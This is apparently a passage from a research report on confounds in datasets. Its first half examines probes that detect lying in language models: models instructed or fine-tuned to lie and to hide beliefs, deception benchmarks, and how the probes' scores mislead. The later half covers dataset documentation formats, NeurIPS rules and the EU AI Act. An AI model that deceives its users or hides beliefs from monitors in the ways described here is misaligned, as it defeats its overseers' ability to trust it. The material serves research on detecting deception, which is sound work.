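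The last third of the training data, called forced-opposite questions, separates truth from obedience by making the true answer disobey the system prompt. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers go into the training data, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The model gives the false answer more than 99% of the probability, so the true answer is also the unlikely one. A probe that treated obedient or likely answers as honest would get this third of its training data wrong.

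The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data around those cues. The scores of 0.980 and 0.976 on the persona data are better evidence, since the probe's training data contained no such personas. The probe also scored at least 0.900 on both Gemma models, with and without the repair. No earlier probe was that consistent, though one did better on the repaired data for Gemma 3 27B (0.934 against 0.900). The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. For a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about that world.

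The training data do not account for the whole improvement. The researchers changed one thing at a time, starting from the probe trained on plain statements:

| Version | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the reply | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements presented as chat replies | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

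Most of the gain on the persona data came from reading the activations at a different point in the text. The forced-opposite questions added nine points on the persona data and accounted for nearly all of the gain on compliance.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks answers. To use the probe, a developer must also choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. One earlier probe was reported to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

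### Whose beliefs make a statement a lie

It is not obvious that a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model says consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times in the assistant role and kept only the questions where the answers agreed with the facts.

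Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag falsehoods even in role-play, because a user who reads a falsehood may come to the same harm whether the model was deceiving or acting. Smith and colleagues point out, however, that actors and novelists say false things without meaning to fool anyone. Natarajan and colleagues want a probe that ignores harmless role-play, and they treat flagging fiction as a fault. Whether role-play is a confound depends on what the detector is for. A company monitoring medical advice might want every known falsehood flagged, while one running a storytelling app would get constant false alarms from the same detector.

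The definition also assumes that a model keeps its default belief while it plays a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide some support for this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used probes to score false statements that historical figures would have believed, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as such a figure raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended these statements just 14% of the time when challenged.

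Fine-tuning that induced broad misbehaviour had a deeper effect on the model than the other training. Truth-probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and in a wider test the model defended 56% of the false claims when challenged. The probes may have confounds of their own, but the challenges do not depend on them. The challenge results suggest that researchers should check the default belief again after such training instead of assuming that it has survived.

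If a dataset keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly, the assistant's beliefs always match the accepted facts, so a probe's scores cannot show whether it tracks the beliefs or the facts. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the two.

### Why real deception is hard to label

Developers most want to detect a model that deceives them to achieve a goal of its own. Invented personas and forced answers are substitutes for this kind of deception. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough examples they can confidently label as the real thing, and they give three reasons.

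Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may have learned only to respond to the name, without any aim of misleading her. To find out, they would have to vary what the model believes about Alice and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The model may also treat the situation as fiction. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face, then assured the President that all was well. The benchmark would label this reply a lie, though the model seems to have been writing a story.

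Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini believed this, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Labelling examples from the model's written reasoning helps, because a stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But any deception that the model did not write about would be labelled honest. A detector could then score well by recognising talk of deception, and testing would not show that it missed unwritten deception.

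Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. It covers six scenarios, some with models instructed to lie and others with models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. But a model trained to lie may not hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding, in which case the detector's result is weak evidence of how well it detects lies.

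Researchers tested whether models trained to believe that the user is male or female, and to deny knowing it, actually held that belief. They gave the models tasks in which gender matters but isn't mentioned, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French. The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user was male treated the user as male in 49% of cases. The researchers' own versions, built on newer models, showed the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases. Even a model that fully held the belief would not show it every time, so the 49% result does not prove that the Liars' Bench model lacked it.

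These versions were among 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief or behaviour. To test lie detectors on the 13, they kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table gives the balanced accuracy of two probes, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that each probe classifies correctly.

| Probe | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
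|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. The researchers say the comparison favours this model because they selected the examples by reading the same reasoning.

### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues drew a different lesson from the failures, arguing in February 2026 that deception is too varied for one probe and that developers should train a separate probe for each kind they worry about. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

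| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the best probe was chosen after the test and its score partly reflects luck. To test whether a developer could choose a probe in advance, the researchers generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, when about three would be expected by chance, and it beat the general probe in 12. But the researchers made these datasets by telling the model either to deceive in a given way or not to, so the instructions again differed between the honest and deceptive examples.

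More varied training data might be a simpler solution. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes trained on text in several styles reached a mean AUC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. Cooney and colleagues had less success when they trained a single probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. Its median balanced accuracy across 31 models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. Accuracy rose sharply on some models and fell sharply on others. This does not rule out matched probes, since the single probe had to cover every kind of lie. A fairer test would compare matched and general probes on true and false answers that share a system prompt.

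## What datasheets and data rules record and leave out

Many confounds come from how people made a dataset. One website supplied all the dance music in Ballroom, one news agency wrote all the genuine articles in Fake and Real News, and different system prompts produced the honest and dishonest examples for lie detectors. These details may not be visible in the finished files, so the creators need to write them down. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for recording them, the datasheet. The name comes from electronics, where each component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

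A datasheet has 57 questions in seven groups. The last question in each group invites other comments, and the table counts the remaining 50.

| Group | Questions | What the creators describe |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why they made the dataset, who they are and who paid |
| Composition | 15 | The examples and labels, missing values, recommended splits, errors, personal or offensive content |
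| Collection process | 11 | How, when and from whom they got the data, and whether people consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What they did to the raw data, and whether they kept a copy |
| Uses | 5 | Past uses, other possible uses and uses to avoid |
| Distribution | 6 | How and when they will release it, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who looks after it, and how they will correct and update it |

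Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read most of the questions before collecting data and answer them afterwards. They revised the form over about two years, partly by testing it with product teams at two American technology companies, and reworded questions to discourage bare yes-or-no answers.

No question mentions confounds or shortcuts, but four come close:

- "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?"
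- If the creators recommend a split into training and test parts, what is the reason for it?
- Is there anything about the composition, collection or processing of the data that "might impact future uses"?
- "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

The question about future uses is the best place for creators to mention a confound. But its examples are unfair treatment of groups and legal or financial harm, so someone documenting dance music might not think of tempo. The answers to all four questions also depend on what the creators already know. If they have never searched for duplicates or run a baseline, they can answer honestly without revealing the problems those checks could find.

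### Data Cards, Nutrition Labels and Croissant

Three later formats change how creators record this information and who can use it. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a format developed at Google with 12 of its teams. A Data Card covers up to 31 themes and arranges the answers from brief to detailed, so both lawyers and engineers can use it. One theme is known patterns, including correlations.

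The template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has a field headed "Known Correlation(s)", where a dataset's creators name two fields that vary together and describe how this affects the data's use and what risks it brings. Of all these formats, this one comes closest to having a place to record a confound. It would suit Ballroom, where the website listed a tempo for each recording, and Fake and Real News, where the subject label revealed the class. It would suit SNLI less well, because the cue was the wording within a single field. Google now describes the template as a historical example that may not reflect current practice.

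The Dataset Nutrition Label, from the Data Nutrition Project, is meant to be read quickly, like the label on a food packet. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, describes a version for a dataset of New York tax bills. Small badges show the answers to common questions, such as whether the data had an ethical review, and other panels list intended uses, high-risk uses and "Inference Risks". A reader would be more likely to notice a warning here than in a long datasheet, but the warning would appear only if someone had found the problem.

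Croissant is a structured text format that describes a dataset's files, columns and licence precisely enough for a program to load the data. An extension for responsible AI (RAI) adds fields for information such as biases and limitations. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification*, the extension's designers chose its fields by comparing existing formats, including Data Cards and Nutrition Labels.

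Most of the added fields still contain prose. A program can check that the prose is there but can't evaluate its content. The field for source datasets is more useful because it contains links. With accurate links, a program could have found the overlaps in the merged COVID-19 X-ray collections before anyone trained a model.

### How many creators fill them in

The largest count comes from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The site offers a template for a dataset card, a short document similar to a datasheet. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 10,054 had no card and 6,578 had an empty one. The other 7,433 had a card with some text, and they accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

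Among those 7,433 cards, 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five suggested sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Creators of popular datasets have more reason to write a good card, so the difference does not show that good cards attract users. The researchers identified sections by their headings and checked only whether they contained text, so a complete card may not be a good one.

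The shortest section was "Considerations for Using the Data", which made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 69.8%. It is also the section where the template prompts creators to discuss biases and other limitations, such as "annotation artifacts", the term Gururangan and colleagues used for the cues in SNLI.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026) also found that popular datasets had more complete cards, and that datasets with crowdsourced annotations tended to have less complete ones (a rank correlation of −0.384 on a scale from −1 to 1). This is a problem because crowdworkers' habits caused the confound in SNLI, and readers would need to know what instructions the workers received. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites several studies that found that documentation was inconsistent or incomplete and that organisations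 had little incentive to improve it.

*CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that over 700,000 datasets have Croissant files. The main hosting sites generate these files automatically and fill in only the basic fields, such as file names and column types, so the count is weak evidence of how many creators have described their data.

*CroissantMiner* also cites Yang and colleagues for the claim that creators complete the responsible-AI sections of dataset cards less than 2% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 86.0% of the top 100 cards had text in every section. The 2% figure may reflect how much creators write in those sections rather than how often they fill them in. *CroissantMiner* takes a more relevant figure from *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (2024), by Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, which found that only 40% of the dataset papers it reviewed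 from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, addressed ethical concerns.

None of these studies tests whether people find more faults in a dataset when they have its datasheet. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of cards, and the ratings depended heavily on how comprehensive the content was. A reader can be satisfied with a thorough card and still miss a confound. Pushkarna and colleagues say measuring the value of Data Cards will require wider adoption.

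### A datasheet for Ballroom and SNLI

Datasheets did not exist when either dataset appeared, but some of a datasheet's questions can be answered with what the creators knew at the time.

| Question | Ballroom, 2004 | SNLI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the purpose? | To test whether programs recognise rhythmic patterns | To train and test programs that judge how two sentences relate |
| Where did the data come from? | A website for ballroom dancers | Photo captions, and sentences by about 2,500 online workers |
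| What was the procedure? | Take half-minute excerpts of eight dances, for which the site also listed tempos | Give a worker a caption and ask for one true, one possibly true and one false sentence |
| Could anything affect future uses? | Tempo alone identifies the dance in 82.3% of cases | Workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence |

For Ballroom, a reader who knew about dancing might have been suspicious of the source, since competition organisers set a tempo for each dance. For SNLI, the most revealing answer is the one about procedure, because when a worker writes a sentence to fit a label, the wording may depend on the label. An attentive reader could have thought of testing whether the second sentence alone predicts the label.

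The entries in the last row are generous, because the creators had not treated either fact as a problem and might not have listed it. A datasheet would also have told readers little new, since the researchers published the tempo score and SNLI's writing procedure anyway. Readers still lacked a test result presented as a warning.

In other cases, a datasheet would have supplied information that was left out. The 2016 civil war study, for example, did not report how much of its test data was missing. Two datasheet questions cover this, one about missing information and one about preprocessing, which lists "processing of missing values" as an example. An honest answer would have disclosed the gaps, and a detailed one would have shown that the researchers used the outcome to fill them. GTZAN came without a list of its recordings, and a full account of its sources would have made the repeated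 artists easy to count.

Other confounds become visible only when someone measures them. The table lists four measurements that no datasheet question requires.

| Measurement | What it showed | Nearest datasheet question |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a single feature | Tempo gave 82.3% accuracy on Ballroom | Could anything affect future uses? |
| Score from part of the input | The second sentence gave 67.0% on SNLI | Could anything affect future uses? |
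| Labels counted by metadata | Subject separated all real articles from fake ones in Fake and Real News | What are the sizes of any subgroups? (only for data about people) |
| Duplicates across the split | 19.4% of test articles in Fake and Real News were also in the training data | Are there errors or redundancies? |

Larson (2022), in *Towards Yet Another Checklist for New Datasets*, proposes questions that address confounds much more directly. Dataset creators would state what they did to detect or reduce annotation artifacts, how they split the data, and whether they provided a separate challenge set. They would also publish their instructions to crowdworkers and report baseline scores. Larson notes that if a simple baseline does well, either the task is easy or the data contain spurious cues.

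A creator could still answer the question about artifacts with "nothing", but readers would then know that nobody had looked. The proposal is an opinion paper, and Larson does not report testing the questions.

### Reflection, and its limits

Gebru and colleagues mainly want datasheet questions to make dataset creators think about their choices, so they oppose generating datasheets automatically, even though it would save time. They also hope that a record of how people collected the data will let others build a similar dataset. A second dataset would help expose confounds, since a model that relies on an accident of how the first was collected may fail on the second.

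Pushkarna and colleagues describe two cases in which a card had this effect. In one, a team had labelled the apparent age of people in 30,000 photographs, and its card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". When reviewers asked why, the team attributed the unknown labels to the size of the boxes drawn around people, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the picture. The team then added a section on box sizes to the card. Developers who read it could see that a model trained on these photographs might learn to associate small figures with an unknown age.

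In the other case, a team spent about 20 hours on a card for a translation dataset and reconsidered how it had selected the data. Both accounts come from the people who designed the card format and helped the teams, so they show that a card can prompt useful questions but not how often it does.

The same study also provides much of the evidence against documentation. The first team began its card after finishing the dataset, and the second found that some of the comments would have been more useful at the design stage. Other teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which spread errors from one card to the next. Some deleted questions or, when unsure of the answer, wrote "N/A", which a reader could easily take to mean that the problem did not arise.

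The people who fill in a datasheet also want others to use their dataset. This can affect even honest answers, because most of the questions let them decide what is worth mentioning. Like the REFORMS checklist and the reporting standards for medical AI, a datasheet depends on the knowledge and candour of whoever fills it in. But anyone with the data can recalculate a baseline score.

Gebru and colleagues accept that dataset creators cannot foresee every use. But a record of which hospital, scanner and patient each chest X-ray came from would still have helped the researchers who later combined X-ray collections to study COVID-19. Documentation is most valuable for facts like these, which nobody can reliably recover from the files later. It is a poor substitute for testing when the creators don't know that a confound exists.

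### What NeurIPS requires

Most of these formats are voluntary, but a conference can refuse to publish a paper without them. In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) renamed its separate track for dataset work the Evaluations and Datasets track and stated that authors must explain what claims a dataset can support. Authors already had to submit a Croissant file with every new dataset. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now also include responsible-AI fields.

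The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) list eight required fields:

- limitations, including uses that the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses, with evidence that the data measure what they are supposed to
- possible effects on society
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- the datasets from which this one derives
- how people or programs collected, processed and annotated the data

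Leaving out this information can be grounds for rejection. According to the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, the organisers checked the files after the deadline and rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid one. Reviewers then received an automatic report on whether the links worked and the fields were present. They had to judge the content themselves and report placeholder text, which could also lead to rejection without a full review.

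The field for intended uses comes closest to requiring a check for confounds. The guidance that accompanies NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* suggests evidence such as scores for several models, expert checks of the labels, human scores and independent audits. SNLI's creators could have supplied model scores and label checks in 2015, and both would have looked reassuring. An independent audit might have found the confound, but it is only one of the suggested options.

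Other parts of the guidance would have been more helpful. Authors who take data from a single institution, such as the Reuters articles in Fake and Real News, should explain how that institution's practices may have shaped the data. Authors should also describe the instructions given to annotators. SNLI's instructions included example sentences that may have encouraged the telltale wording.

None of the eight fields records a partial-input score or a count of duplicates across the split. The track does invite papers that audit or stress-test existing datasets, and reviewers of new benchmarks have to consider whether models could overfit to them. NeurIPS therefore encourages researchers to look for confounds but does not require dataset creators to report a test for them.

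### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but its main data rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help diagnose patients. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must follow these rules. Researchers who only publish a dataset are not providers, so the Act would not have required anything of the people who made Ballroom or SNLI.

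Under Article 10, as adopted in 2024, a provider has to manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes:

- recording where the data came from and how people collected, labelled and cleaned them
- stating what the data are supposed to measure
- looking for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and taking measures against them
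- identifying gaps in the data that would prevent compliance

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system.

Annex IV lists the technical documents that a provider must prepare. Where relevant, these include "datasheets" that describe the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. The provider must also describe its test data and keep signed and dated test reports.

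Suppose a company sells a pneumonia detector that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. This could harm patients, so Article 10 gives a regulator good reason to ask whether the company looked for such a bias. An obvious first check would be a table of pneumonia rates by hospital. But the Article doesn't name that check or any other, and the company could argue that comparing results for men and women was enough.

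No provider has to meet these requirements yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices, so it would apply to the pneumonia detector.

European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific practices. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding requirements. The standard for data is prEN 18284, where "pr" marks a draft. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists five major European AI standards that have already appeared, including one on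 quality management from 2026, but the data standard is not among them.

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the standard will define ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. A dataset can do well on most of these measures and still be confounded, as SNLI is despite its accurate labels.

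The draft may go further. James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for it, outlines the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version has sections on removing bias from data and from annotations, where a measure of association between labels and other properties could fit. Another section covers the "semantic independence of testing data", which the outline does not define. If the phrase only means that no training example may reappear in the test data in different words, a random split without such duplicates would be enough. If it means that the test data must come from a different source, providers would have to run a test that can expose many of the confounds a random split misses.
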